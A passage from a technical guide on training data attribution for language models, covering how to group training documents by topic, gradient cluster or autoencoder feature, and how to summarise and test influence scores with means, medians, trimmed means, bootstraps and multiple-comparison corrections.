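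Diao and colleagues used clusters to search for a good mixture of pretraining data. They made 1,000 clusters, kept 240 after a quality check and merged these into about twenty. The number of clusters had little effect on average benchmark accuracy, which stayed between 59.9% and 60.6% with initial numbers from 48 to 2,000 and final numbers from 15 to 30. An influence ranking could still change with the number of clusters. Using the procedure for attribution would also mean skipping the quality check if the model trained on the low-quality pages, because those pages can have influence too.

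### Clusters of gradients

Two documents about the same subject can affect a model differently, so another option is to cluster documents by their gradients. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) studies this clustering together with a faster way to score groups.

The usual method computes a gradient for each example, turns each gradient into a score and adds up the scores. Ley and colleagues put all the examples in a group into one batch, compute the gradient of the batch's total loss and score that gradient once. For influence functions and TracIn, this gives exactly the sum of the individual scores, with the same errors.

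Grouping saves time because it requires one gradient per group instead of one per example. In experiments by Ley and colleagues, a batch took roughly as long as a single example. Groups too large for one batch take longer, so making them larger still brings little further gain. They report speed-ups of 10 to 50 times in several settings, but the speed-up was much smaller when another part of the calculation was slow. With an iterative estimate of the inverse Hessian on small colour photographs, groups of 256 only reduced the time from 835 to 447 seconds.

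Grouping changes the curvature matrix in methods that build it from gradients, such as TRAK. The matrix is normally the sum of ggᵀ over the examples, where g is an example's gradient. Two examples with gradients g and −g contribute 2ggᵀ when counted separately, but nothing as a group, because their gradients sum to zero. The grouped matrix approximates the per-example matrix much better when the gradients in each group point in similar directions.

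Another drawback is that only the total is left, so a practitioner can't later compute a median, check whether effects cancelled inside the group, or regroup the scores. For a report about topics, it is usually better to store individual scores if there is enough compute.

Ley and colleagues compared groups formed at random with groups formed by clustering the raw inputs, the model's internal representations, or the gradients at its last layer. When they removed the highest-scoring groups and retrained the model, accuracy consistently fell most with the gradient clusters. With groups of 64, the top random groups were about half helpful and half harmful examples, while the top gradient cluster contained only helpful ones.

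For gradient clusters on the colour photographs, groups of 4, 16 and 64 did about as well as individual examples in this test. Group size mattered more for finding wrong labels. Ley and colleagues changed some labels at random, then checked examples from the lowest-scoring groups first. The table gives the area under the curve of errors found against examples checked, which is about 0.5 for a random order.

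| Data and method | Single examples | Groups of 4 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 | Groups of 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour photographs, TracIn | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.707 |
| Handwritten digits, TracIn | 0.637 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.529 |
| Questions and answers, influence functions | 0.667 | 0.695 | 0.684 | 0.605 | 0.508 |
| Credit applications, influence functions | 0.604 | 0.582 | 0.552 | 0.495 | 0.510 |

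No group size was safe in every setting. Groups of 256 worked as well as single examples on the photographs but were close to useless in the other three settings.

Grouping looked much better when Ley and colleagues removed the examples that seemed least important. After they removed 75% of the question-answering data using TracIn scores for single examples, accuracy was 46.4%, no better than guessing. With groups of 1,024, it was 83.3%. However, the tables do not include random removal, which might also have done well. Heo and colleagues found that selecting data by additive scores could be worse than selecting it at random, and large groups may simply avoid part of that problem by keeping the data more varied.

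### Clusters of predicted influence

In *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) clustered documents by their expected influence as part of Group-MATES, their method for selecting pretraining data. They took a partly trained language model, trained it briefly on pairs of documents, and recorded how much its loss fell on 128 reference examples. They then used 80,000 such pairs to teach a small embedding model to predict this drop from the documents' text.

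If s₁ and s₂ are the predicted influences of two documents and c is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the prediction for the pair starts out as

s₁ + (1 − c) s₂,

and training adjusts two constants in the formula. When the embeddings are identical, c is 1 and the second document adds nothing. When they are unrelated, c is 0 and the influences simply add. When c is negative, the second document counts for more than it would alone. In one pair with this kind of interaction, one document used a greatest common divisor to solve a problem and the other defined the term.

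Yu and colleagues used k-means to group these embeddings into 10,000 clusters, and compared them with clusters from an ordinary text embedding model. Influence varied much less within the influence-aware clusters. The researchers measured this by replacing each document's influence with its cluster's average and computing the Spearman correlation with the original influences.

Suppose four documents have scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the clusters are {4, 3} and {2, 1}, the documents' cluster averages are 3.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and the correlation between scores and averages is 0.89. With clusters {4, 2} and {3, 1}, the correlation is 0.45. Yu and colleagues found a higher correlation for influence-aware clusters at every number of clusters they tried.

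The test works for any grouping, so a practitioner could use it to compare grouping by topic with grouping by embedding cluster. The two groupings should have similar numbers and sizes of groups, because smaller groups score higher automatically. Even random groups of m documents give a correlation of roughly 1/√m, which is 0.5 for groups of 4 and 0.1 for groups of 100.

Influence-aware clusters also have a built-in advantage when tested for whether their documents have similar influence. A document's predicted influence is a linear function of its embedding, so documents with nearby embeddings must have similar predictions. Using separately calculated scores makes the test more convincing and also avoids selection bias.

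In practice, influence-aware clusters did slightly better than ordinary ones. On 22 benchmark tasks, a model with 412 million parameters scored 0.235 with influence-aware clusters, 0.233 with ordinary ones and 0.214 with random data. The whole selection procedure used about 12% of the total compute.

Redundancy is a more basic problem with using such clusters for attribution. Yu and colleagues found that documents in the same cluster were more redundant with each other than documents in different clusters were. Similar scores make a group's average more representative, but redundancy makes the sum a worse estimate of the effect of removing the group. The clusters also have no natural names, and they depend on the reference examples, so a new query may need new clusters.

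### Features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable subject or style, so each one can define a group of all the training examples that activate it.

Kowal and colleagues used these groups with a method they call Concept Influence. It changes the query rather than the training side of the influence formula. Instead of the loss on a particular answer, the query is

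vᵀa(x),

where a(x) is the model's internal activity on the text x and v is a direction that represents a concept. The score estimates how a training example changes the strength of that concept in the model. Computing it took almost exactly as long as an ordinary influence function.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, was fine-tuned on a dataset of opinions. Half of the answers were ordinary, and half were extreme or conspiratorial. The experiment studied the "evil" trait, using a direction v for it, and another language model rated the trait in the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100.

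When asked about revenge, the fine-tuned model gave violent advice mixed with remarks about identity checks and privacy. The top groups by ordinary influence were about legal terms, tax relief and food. Under Concept Influence, the top groups were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all of their influence came from the extreme answers. These groups are far easier to connect with the trait, but the comparison covers only one answer. The features came from an autoencoder for a different model, Gemma, so they reflect how Gemma represents the text and may miss distinctions that matter in Qwen.

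Kowal and colleagues then filtered the data by concept. They removed whole groups, starting with the most influential, until they had removed a chosen share of the data, and then retrained the model. They also did this starting with the least influential groups. Concept Influence lowered or raised the trait more than ordinary influence functions, especially when the researchers removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

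The top 20% of concepts covered 70% of the training examples under Concept Influence, compared with about 50% under ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues suggest that concentrating influence in fewer, related concepts may explain the better filtering. Once they had removed more than half of the data, Concept Influence also identified the extreme answers more precisely. But high coverage isn't an advantage in itself, because a feature that is active on many examples can have a large total influence even if each example matters little, and removing a concept that covers much of the dataset isn't very targeted.

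Kowal and colleagues chose autoencoder features because using them is efficient and simple, and they explicitly don't claim that this is the best way to group a dataset. The filtering experiment compares two ways of scoring the same kind of group, so it doesn't show that these groups are better than topics or embedding clusters. Kowal and colleagues think filtering whole groups may be more robust than filtering single examples, but they leave a principled method for scoring groups to future work.

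### Group size and sampling

The size of a group and the number of documents scored from it are separate choices. For example, a practitioner might score a thousand documents from a topic that contains ten million. Scoring more would make the topic's average more precise, whereas merging the topic with another would change what the average measures. It is therefore better to choose the group size to suit the decision the scores will inform, and then score enough documents for a precise average.

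If single scores have a standard deviation of s and their errors are independent, the difference between the averages of two groups has a standard error of s√(2/m), where m is the number of documents scored in each group. To detect a difference of 0.1s at two standard errors, m must be at least 800. Groups with fewer documents than the calculation requires should go into a broader category that the practitioner chose before seeing any scores, or appear in the results with a warning.

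A proportional sample gives rare groups too few scores. Personal blogs make up 22.9% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus and entertainment 8.1%, while academic writing makes up 2.7% and industrial topics 1.7%. If topic and format were independent, a proportional sample of a million documents would include about 18,500 personal blogs about entertainment but only about 460 academic texts about industry. Sampling the same number from each bin avoids this. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), an interactive page for Matlin and colleagues' study, lists 5.68 million unique documents in a sample stratified by bin, or about 9,900 per bin on average. If a bin has too few documents, repeating them adds no information.

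Sampling the same number of examples from each group works for comparing group averages, but calculating each group's total contribution requires the original proportions. A group with an average of 0.5 that makes up 1% of the corpus contributes 0.005 to the corpus average. A group with an average of 0.1 that makes up 20% contributes 0.02, four times as much. The Hessian also describes the loss on the real training data, so a practitioner should estimate it from a proportional sample or weight the equal sample to match the corpus proportions.

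### Near-duplicates and overlapping groups

A hundred copies of a press release have almost the same score, so treating the scores as independent makes an average look far too precise. The sample should include one copy, with a count of how many the model trained on, so that the practitioner can weight it correctly. All the copies should belong to the same group. If a classifier puts half under Politics and half under Finance & Business, removing either topic leaves the text in the training data, so both topics may seem unimportant when tested by retraining.

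When groups overlap, the same influence can be counted more than once. Suppose a document with a score of 6 activates three autoencoder features. If it counts fully in each feature's group, it adds 18 points across the three groups. Full counting is still correct for estimating the effect of removing every document with one particular feature, but the group totals can't be added together. They can be added if each group receives 2 points, or if the document belongs only to the group of its strongest feature.

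### Repeating the analysis with a second grouping

A topic can seem influential because of another property of its documents, such as their format. Suppose tutorials have an average score of 0.4 and blogs 0.1, whatever their topic. A topic with 80% tutorials and 20% blogs will average 0.34, while one with the opposite proportions will average 0.16. Comparing the two topics within each format shows that the difference comes entirely from format.

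If the practitioner has stored the individual scores, repeating the analysis with a second grouping only requires adding them up differently. The second grouping should divide the data in a substantially different way from the first. Embedding clusters are a fairly weak check on a result about topics because they mostly follow topic. Format is a better check, since its normalised mutual information with topic is only about 0.10. Source is also worth trying where records exist. If a topic's high average disappears within every format, the report should attribute the effect to format rather than topic.

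## Mean, median and other summaries of a group

After choosing the groups, a practitioner has to summarise each group's scores in one or two numbers, usually the mean, the median or both. The two are nearly equal when scores are spread symmetrically around a centre. Influence scores are long-tailed, though, so the choice between them can change which topic appears to matter most, or even whether a topic appears to help. Three invented bins, each with ten documents, show how this happens.

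| Bin | Scores | Sum | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Nine of 0.01, one of 5 | 5.09 | 0.509 | 0.01 |
| B | Ten of 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | Eight of −0.1, one of 2, one of 3 | 4.2 | 0.42 | −0.1 |

The mean puts A first and B last, while the median puts B first. In bin C the mean and median have opposite signs.

### How long the tail is

Grosse and colleagues measured the tail for a model with 52 billion parameters. They scored 5 million training sequences for each query and fitted curves to the 500 highest scores. A power law fitted best for most queries. Under a power law, the chance that a score exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. Doubling x divides that chance by about 2.8 if α is 1.5, and by 8 if α is 3.

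The variance of a power law is infinite if α is 2 or less. The measured variance of a real set of scores is always finite, but it keeps growing as the practitioner scores more documents, because it depends on the few largest scores.

Grosse and colleagues reported exponents of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57 for three queries and concluded that the scores had infinite standard deviations. This is correct if the exponents describe the density of the scores, which falls one power faster than the chance of exceeding x, so that α is 1.1, 1.28 and 1.57. However, the paper's formula uses the exponents as α, which would make the standard deviations finite. The tails are heavy in both cases, but it is unclear how heavy.

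Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found somewhat lighter tails. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones as queries for each model. On a plot of log score against log rank for the top 500 documents, the average slopes were between −0.32 and −0.38. If the score at rank k is proportional to k^(−b), the tail exponent α is 1/b, so these slopes correspond to exponents of about 2.6 to 3.1, which are large enough for the variance to be finite.

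Influence was also fairly concentrated. In a model with 22 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Ruis and colleagues report that the top 5% of documents accounted for about 20%. Both calculations ignore negative scores. Grosse and colleagues suspect that theirs understates the concentration, since many of the small positive scores may be noise that negative scores would cancel.

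Newer work gives less detail about single documents. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that each test example relied on only a few fine-tuning examples, but it does not fit a distribution to the tail of the scores. Matlin and colleagues found an extreme value even among averages of many documents. They standardised each bin's mean score by subtracting the average of all 576 bins and dividing by the standard deviation across bins. For a benchmark about social situations, one bin had a standardised score of 16.0. Its square is 256, and the squares of all the standardised scores add up to about 576, so this bin accounts for about 44% of the variance between bins. If the scores were standardised again without it, the other bins' scores would be about a third larger.

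The published fits describe the top 0.01% of a whole corpus, not the documents on one topic. If a topic is typical of the corpus, a sample of 10,000 of its documents contains on average one from the top 0.01%, and 37% of such samples contain none. Two samples drawn the same way from the same topic can therefore have noticeably different means.

### What each summary predicts

The mean times the number of documents is the summed influence, which is the first-order prediction for the effect of removing the whole group. The mean estimates the average effect of removing one document at random. The median does not predict the effect of removing the group. Multiplying bin C's median by ten gives −1, which suggests that the query's loss would fall without the bin, but the bin's summed influence predicts a rise of 4.2.

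The median instead describes a typical member. In bin C, 80% of the documents have slightly harmful scores, which can't be seen from the mean of 0.42. In bin B, every document has the same modest positive score. B is therefore the better example of text that generally helps, although removing A or C should have a larger effect.

Means also combine easily. Multiplying each bin's mean by its size and adding the results gives the total for a topic, so a practitioner can merge formats into topics without going back to the individual scores. Medians do not combine in this way. The groups {0, 0, 9} and {1, 1, 1} have medians of 0 and 1, and their union has a median of 1. The groups {0, 0, 0} and {0, 1, 9} also have medians of 0 and 1, but their union has a median of 0. If only the median of each bin is published, readers cannot work out the median for a whole topic or its total influence.

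### An error or the document that taught the fact

The right summary of bin A depends on whether the score of 5 is correct. If it is an error and the true value is 0.01, the bin's true mean is also 0.01, and each document in B is twenty times as influential as one in A. If the score is correct, the median does not reflect the document that supplies 98% of the bin's influence.

Some extreme scores look like errors. Ruis and colleagues asked the larger model for the slope of a line through two points, and the highest-scoring document was a web page about a lunar eclipse in 1946. This was the only query whose top document was unrelated, but they noticed seemingly irrelevant documents more often with the larger model than the smaller one. Grosse and colleagues found that sequences whose influence came from only a handful of tokens often appeared irrelevant to the query. They marked these sequences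 as spurious but left open whether the scores were wrong or reflected a real effect.

Retraining experiments give mixed evidence. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that, for every behaviour except refusal, removing the top-scoring 10% of 25,000 fine-tuning documents and retraining worked no better than removing a random 10%. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment with bad career advice, however, removing the most influential examples reduced misalignment more than random removal did.

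Other extreme scores are meaningful, and discarding the tail as noise would remove relevant documents. When Grosse and colleagues used queries that quoted famous passages, the top-scoring sequences contained the same passages. Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 55% of their factual questions in the 500 highest-scoring documents (the top 0.01%) with the smaller model, and 30% with the larger one.

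Even so, one document rarely explains an answer by itself. An influence of 1 in Grosse and colleagues' units means adding a copy of the sequence would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a score above 1. Sindlinger and colleagues chose to study facts and grammatical patterns that plausibly depend on specific examples, and still concluded that interactions between examples played a considerable role.

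Bin A is therefore more extreme than most real bins, and its outlier is easy to see. Grosse and colleagues, however, found that influence declined smoothly from the top of the ranking, so any cut-off between outliers and ordinary scores is partly arbitrary. Investigating the largest scores is better than deleting them automatically. A practitioner can read the documents and recompute their scores with another seed, another damping value and a paraphrased query. A document that contains the answer and keeps its high score should stay in the total.

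### How precise each summary is

The breakdown point of a summary is the smallest share of scores that could move it without limit if they were wrong. A single score is enough for the mean, while the median requires half of them. One bad score can distort the mean even in a large bin, because most scores are tiny. If 10,000 documents have a true mean of 0.0001, one erroneous score of 1 roughly doubles the computed mean.

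Heavy tails also make the mean slow to settle, even when every score is correct. The sampling error of an average over m documents normally shrinks like m^(−1/2). If α is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks more slowly, like

m^(−(1 − 1/α)).

At α = 1.5 this is m^(−1/3). With 10,000 documents the factor is about 0.046 instead of 0.01, and halving the error takes eight times as many documents instead of four. At α = 1.1, the factor is 0.43 and halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many. If the tail exponents are close to Ruis and colleagues' values, the usual m^(−1/2) rate applies, but a small sample can still underestimate the error by missing the documents with the largest scores. Bootstrap intervals can underestimate it for the same reason, since they only resample the observed scores.

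This problem arises from sampling. If a practitioner scores every document in a topic, the tail adds no sampling error, and the only error left is in the scores.

The median's standard error is approximately

1 / (2p√m),

where p is the density of scores at the median. Suppose 2% of a bin's scores lie within a window of width 0.001 around the median, which makes p equal to 20. With 10,000 documents, the standard error is then 0.00025. The tail does not appear in the formula. For a normal distribution the median is about 25% less precise than the mean, but for long-tailed scores it is usually far more precise.

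Precise medians are of little use if they are close to zero for every topic. Replacing bin A's score of 5 with 0.01 would leave its median unchanged. A ranking by median may therefore be stable but reflect small differences among documents that barely affect the query. The median also doesn't remove errors that all the documents in a topic share.

### Compromises between the mean and the median

Several summaries limit the effect of extreme scores while using more of the scores than the median does. Their formulas use the sorted scores s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₘ and treat the k lowest and k highest as extreme, for a chosen number k.

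The trimmed mean drops the extreme scores:

(sₖ₊₁ + … + sₘ₋ₖ) / (m − 2k).

The winsorised mean keeps the documents but pulls their scores in to the nearest remaining value:

(k sₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₁ + … + sₘ₋ₖ + k sₘ₋ₖ) / m.

With k equal to 10% of the documents, each has a breakdown point of just over 10%. The median of means divides the documents at random into blocks of equal size, computes the mean of each block and takes the median of those means. The summaries in the last two rows of the table use only the signs of the scores or their order. The ranks run from 1 for the lowest score among all thirty documents to 30 for the highest.

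| Summary | Bin A | Bin B | Bin C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Winsorised mean, 10% at each end | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Median of means, five blocks of two | 0.01 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Share of positive scores | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Average rank | 14.7 | 22.5 | 9.3 |

Trimming 20% at each end instead of 10% changes bin C's trimmed mean from 0.16 to −0.1. The sign therefore depends on the trimming level k, which the practitioner chooses, so a report should show the trimmed mean for several values of k.

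Trimming works best if the two tails are similar, because the amounts removed from each end then roughly balance. If the positive tail is longer, the trimmed mean is systematically lower than the mean. The difference can be large. For Grosse and colleagues' queries, dropping the top 1% would remove between 12% and 52% of the positive influence. Multiplying the trimmed mean by the group's size is therefore not a safe way to predict the effect of removing the group.

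The median of means is the only one of these designed to estimate the ordinary mean. If the variance σ² is finite, the mean of a block of b documents is within 2σ/√b of the true mean at least three quarters of the time. The median of the block means can be further off than that only if at least half of the block means are. With K blocks, the probability of this is at most e^(−K/8).

For 10,000 documents in 80 blocks of 125, the error of the median of the block means exceeds 0.18σ with a probability below 1 in 20,000. At the same probability, the variance alone guarantees only that the error of the ordinary mean is within about 1.5σ. The method protects against rare, very bad estimates but may not reduce the typical error. It also fails when influence is concentrated in a few documents. If one document supplies nearly all of a topic's influence, it falls into one block and the median ignores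 it. Because the division into blocks is random, a practitioner should repeat it and check that the answer barely changes.

The share of positive scores is easy to explain, and with 10,000 documents its standard error is at most half a percentage point. It ignores the size of the scores, which is why bin C does so badly. It can also fail to distinguish groups when almost all the data help. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which fine-tuned language models as tutors for low-resource languages, found that most of its training examples had positive average influence on the validation set. A topic with 80% positive scores would be unremarkable in such a dataset, so the share for the whole corpus should appear beside the share for each topic.

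Average rank avoids this problem because it compares documents with each other. It is easy to interpret with only two groups, because it then depends on how often a random document from one outscores a random document from the other. A document from A outscores one from B only 10% of the time. But ranks lose the units of the scores, and a group's average rank can change when the practitioner adds unrelated documents to the comparison.

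### Averaging over questions and documents

A benchmark has many questions, so each document has many scores. The order of aggregating over documents and questions matters a lot for medians but not for means, since averaging in either order gives the mean of all the scores.

Suppose a bin has three documents and the benchmark has three questions. Each document scores 3 on a different question and 0 on the other two. Averaging over questions first gives each document a score of 1, so the median document scores 1. Taking the median over documents first gives 0 for every question, and these average to 0. The second method makes the bin look irrelevant even though its documents together answer every question.

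Factual benchmarks may behave similarly. Ruis and colleagues correlated the scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions. In the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.06 between factual questions but 0.32 between questions about the slope of a line. A document that helps with one factual question usually has little effect on another, so a median over factual questions would mostly discard the useful documents. A median is less harmful when the questions all test the same procedure.

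The sensible default is to take the mean over questions first and then summarise the documents. The mean over questions gives each document's influence on the benchmark's average loss, which is a well-defined query. It also needs much less computation than a median, because the practitioner can average the questions' gradients in advance and compute one score per document. A median over questions needs a score for every pair of question and document. In Matlin and colleagues' study, that would be about 57 billion scores for the social benchmark's 10,000 questions and the sample of 5.68 million documents.

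A few questions can still dominate the mean. Ruis and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing each question's scores by the information content of the model's answer (the negative logarithm of its probability). Otherwise, long answers would tend to have larger scores because there is more to predict. This changes the query from the total loss to a weighted average, so a report should state the weights. Scaling each question's gradient to unit length also gives questions equal weight, but only if it is done before averaging.

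### Dividing by the size of the gradient

Part of the tail comes from documents with very large gradients. A score is essentially the size of the document's gradient multiplied by how well its direction matches the query. Suppose bin A's outlier has a gradient of size 50 and a match of 0.1, so its score is 5, while all the other documents in A and B have gradients of size 1. Dividing each score by the size of the document's gradient reduces the outlier's score to 0.1. The mean of bin A then falls from 0.509 to 0.019, below B's 0.2, so the mean ranks the bins in the same order as the median.

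Normalised scores are bounded, so their variance is finite and no single document can move the mean of a large bin much. TrackStar's scores lie between −1 and 1, so changing one document in a bin of 10,000 moves the mean by at most 0.0002. Tail exponents from unnormalised scores therefore do not apply to studies that use TrackStar.

Normalised scores no longer predict the effect of removing an example. The outlier's original score estimated that the query's loss would rise by 5 if the outlier were removed, whereas its normalised score of 0.1 describes only the direction of its gradient.

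Ruis and colleagues used both kinds of score. They used scores that kept the size of the document's gradient to measure how much influence the top documents held. Before reading those documents, they divided the scores by the gradient's size and ranked the documents again to filter out some of the noise. Each score suits its use, since a total needs the original units and a reader wants relevant documents.

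### Rank and Vote

A single influence score already involves averaging, because it adds up contributions from the model's layers and from every validation example. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested two alternatives to this averaging. They were concerned that opposing contributions could cancel and that a few large ones could outweigh the rest.

In both alternatives, each pair of a validation example q and a layer l ranks all the training examples. Let c(z, q, l) be the number of training examples that score lower than z for that pair. The two rules are

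Rank(z) = Σ c(z, q, l),

Vote(z) = −Σ max(k − c(z, q, l), 0).

Under Vote, each pair gives k votes to the lowest-scoring training example, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. With k = 2, the lowest example gets two votes, the second lowest gets one and the others get none. A training example with many votes is a candidate for removal. If an example has the lowest score for three pairs, at −1 each, and a score of 10 for a fourth, its mean is 1.75 and a filter based on the mean would probably keep it. Under Vote with k = 2, the same example gets six votes from the first three pairs, and the score of 10 does not reduce that total.

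Vitel and Chhabra added label noise to eight language-understanding tasks, fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters, removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest scores and retrained. They repeated each configuration with ten seeds. On Mistral 7B, Vote improved accuracy over the mean on most tasks for TracIn and for DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions. It reduced accuracy for gradient cosine, possibly because cosine scores are already bounded, so large scores dominated the mean less. Rank was usually weaker than Vote, though it did slightly better for DataInf on a small Llama model.

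Part of the gain may come from the choice of validation examples rather than from how the scores are aggregated, because Rank and Vote use only the examples that the model answered correctly, while the mean uses all of them. Vote suits filtering better than attribution, because it uses only the bottom of each ranking and so cannot distinguish a very helpful example from a neutral one.

A practitioner could apply the idea behind Rank to topics by ranking the bins by mean score for each question, then averaging each bin's ranks. The average rank would show whether a bin does well on many questions or ranks highly because of only a few. This is a useful check on a ranking by means, but it does not estimate the effect of removing a bin.

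### Learning how to pool

Sun and colleagues let a model learn the summary from retraining results. Their method, AirRep, represents each text as an embedding, and the match between a training example and a query is the inner product of their embeddings, aᵢ. The score for a group is a weighted average of the matches:

score = Σ wᵢaᵢ, with wᵢ = e^|aᵢ| / Σ e^|aⱼ|.

AirRep gives most of the weight to examples with a large positive or negative match. If the scores in the three invented bins were matches, A would score 4.71, B 0.2 and C 2.04. So AirRep moves away from the median and towards the extremes. Sun and colleagues justify this by arguing that each query depends on a few examples and the rest add noise.

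The training data for AirRep's embeddings came from fine-tuning a 500-million-parameter model on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each and recording its losses on test questions. AirRep then learned to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss. On four other datasets, its average linear datamodelling score was 0.26, compared with 0.20 for a version with the same kind of encoder and a plain mean, and 0.18 for the best gradient method.

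The learned weights therefore helped mainly in combination with trained embeddings. Adding the same weighting to an untrained embedding model or to a gradient method brought only marginal improvements. AirRep's advantage over the best gradient method also varied by dataset. It scored 0.46 against 0.27 on a dataset about safe and unsafe answers, but the difference was less than 0.02 on two of the other three.

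AirRep's weights always add up to 1, so ten copies of a document get the same score as ten thousand. This did not matter in the tests, which compared subsets of equal size, but it would matter when comparing topics, which differ enormously in size. The tests also used random subsets, which are more alike than topics are. A practitioner would need to train and test the pooling on groups like the ones in the report.

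### Choosing by purpose

| Purpose | Summary |
| --- | --- |
| Predict the effect of removing a group | Summed influence, from unnormalised scores |
| Compare groups of different sizes per document | Mean |
| Describe a typical document | Median and share of positive scores |
| Check whether a few extreme scores decide the ranking | Trimmed means at several levels, or average rank |
| Find documents that contain a particular fact | The top of the ranking, after normalising |

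Every report should give the mean and median for each group, along with the share of the sum of positive scores that comes from the top 1% of documents. Dividing by the net total instead can give a share above 100%, as in bin C, where the two positive scores add up to 5 and the net total is 4.2. The same calculation for the negative scores shows whether a few documents are responsible for most of the harm.

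If all the documents in a group contributed equally, the top 1% would account for 1% of the total. If the mean and median are similar and the top 1% account for a few per cent, the effect is broad and the group's label is probably a fair description of what helped. If the mean is high, the median is near zero and the top 1% account for half of the total, the result depends on about 100 documents in a sample of 10,000. Reading those documents takes an afternoon and is worth doing before attributing the effect to the whole topic.

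It is best to choose the main summary before computing any scores, because a practitioner who tries several summaries on bins like A, B and C can make any of the three look worst and can rank either A or B first.

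## Error bars and tests by removing data

A group's mean score needs an error bar to show how much the score would change if the practitioner repeated the calculation with other documents, questions or training runs. Even a narrow error bar does not show that the model depends on the group. Testing that requires removing the group from the training data.

### The bootstrap over documents

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the scores already computed. For a group with m scored documents, it works like this.

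1. Draw m scores at random from the group, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some documents will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the mean of the draw, or whichever summary the report uses.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Sort the results. The middle 95% of them form a 95% confidence interval, and their standard deviation is the standard error.

Bin C from the earlier example had eight scores of −0.1, one of 2 and one of 3, with a mean of 0.42. The bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.34 and an interval from −0.1 to 1.15. About 11% of the draws contain neither large score, so each of those draws has a mean of −0.1. Ten documents are too few for a reliable interval, but the result shows how much the positive mean depends on two of them.

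Bootstrapping the difference between two topics' means is a better way to compare them than checking whether their intervals overlap. If the means are 0 and 0.3 and each has a standard error of 0.1, the intervals overlap, but the difference has a standard error of 0.14 and is more than two standard errors from zero. If many documents come from one website or are near-copies, the bootstrap should resample them as a group.

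### Adding questions and training runs

Every score in this calculation comes from the same trained model, the same questions and the same method. Resampling the documents doesn't change any of these, so the interval leaves out error from the seed, the choice of questions and any bias in the estimator.

The practitioner can resample the questions and seeds too. With scores from R training runs on Q questions, each round draws R runs, Q questions and m documents, all with replacement, and averages the scores for that combination. The squared standard error is then roughly

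v_run/R + v_question/Q + v_document/m,

where each v is the variance from that source. Some invented but plausible numbers show how much the usual interval can miss.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Number sampled | Standard error from this source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | 1 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| Questions | 0.3 | 100 | 0.030 |
| Training runs | 0.05 | 3 | 0.029 |
| All three | | | 0.043 |

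A bootstrap over documents alone would give an error bar of 0.010, about four times too small. Adding questions or runs would reduce the error here, but scoring more documents would hardly help.

The questions should be resampled if the claim is about social reasoning in general, because they are then a sample of a larger set of possible questions, but not if the claim is about one fixed benchmark. To compare topics, each round of resampling should use the same draw of runs and questions for every topic, so that errors common to all topics cancel.

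Three runs are too few to bootstrap well. One draw in nine consists of the same run three times, and the bootstrap standard error is about 18% smaller than the usual formula gives. It is better to compute the group's mean separately for each run, report all three means, and use the t-distribution, which allows for small samples. The 95% interval is then the average of the three means plus or minus 4.3 times their standard deviation divided by √3.

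Resampling cannot reveal a bias that every run shares, such as a preference for long documents.

### When the variance is infinite

The bootstrap works for a mean when no single score in a large sample affects the mean much. When the scores have infinite variance, the largest one accounts for a sizeable part of the mean's error, however many documents are scored. A bootstrap draw leaves that score out 37% of the time, includes it once 37% of the time, twice 18% of the time and more often in the other 8%. The bootstrap means therefore fall into clusters, spaced by the largest score divided by the sample size m, and the interval depends on the largest score in that particular sample.

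As m grows, the clusters merge if the variance is finite, because this spacing shrinks faster than the standard error, but they remain if the variance is infinite, because the two shrink at the same rate. A quick check is to compare the largest score divided by m with the bootstrap's standard error. In bin C these are 0.3 and 0.34, so the interval mostly reflects how many times each draw includes the highest-scoring document.

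One remedy is to draw much smaller samples, of k documents out of m, and rescale the spread of their means. With a tail exponent α between 1 and 2, the rescaling factor is (k/m)^(1 − 1/α). If α is 1.5 and the means of 1,000-document samples mostly fall within 0.05 of the full mean, the error for 100,000 documents is about 0.011, whereas the usual square-root rule would give 0.005. The result depends on α, and it is unclear from the published fits whether the variance of influence scores is infinite. Normalised scores avoid the problem, and the ordinary bootstrap also works for the median.

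### Testing 576 groups

A researcher with 576 bins may want to know which ones differ from the corpus average. A bin's p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the bin did not really differ. A test at the 5% level wrongly flags one in twenty of the bins that do not differ, so if none of the 576 differed, it would still flag about 29 (576 × 0.05 = 28.8).

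The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common one, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. A bin then needs a p-value below 0.000087, or a difference of about 3.9 standard errors instead of 2. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but it misses many real differences.

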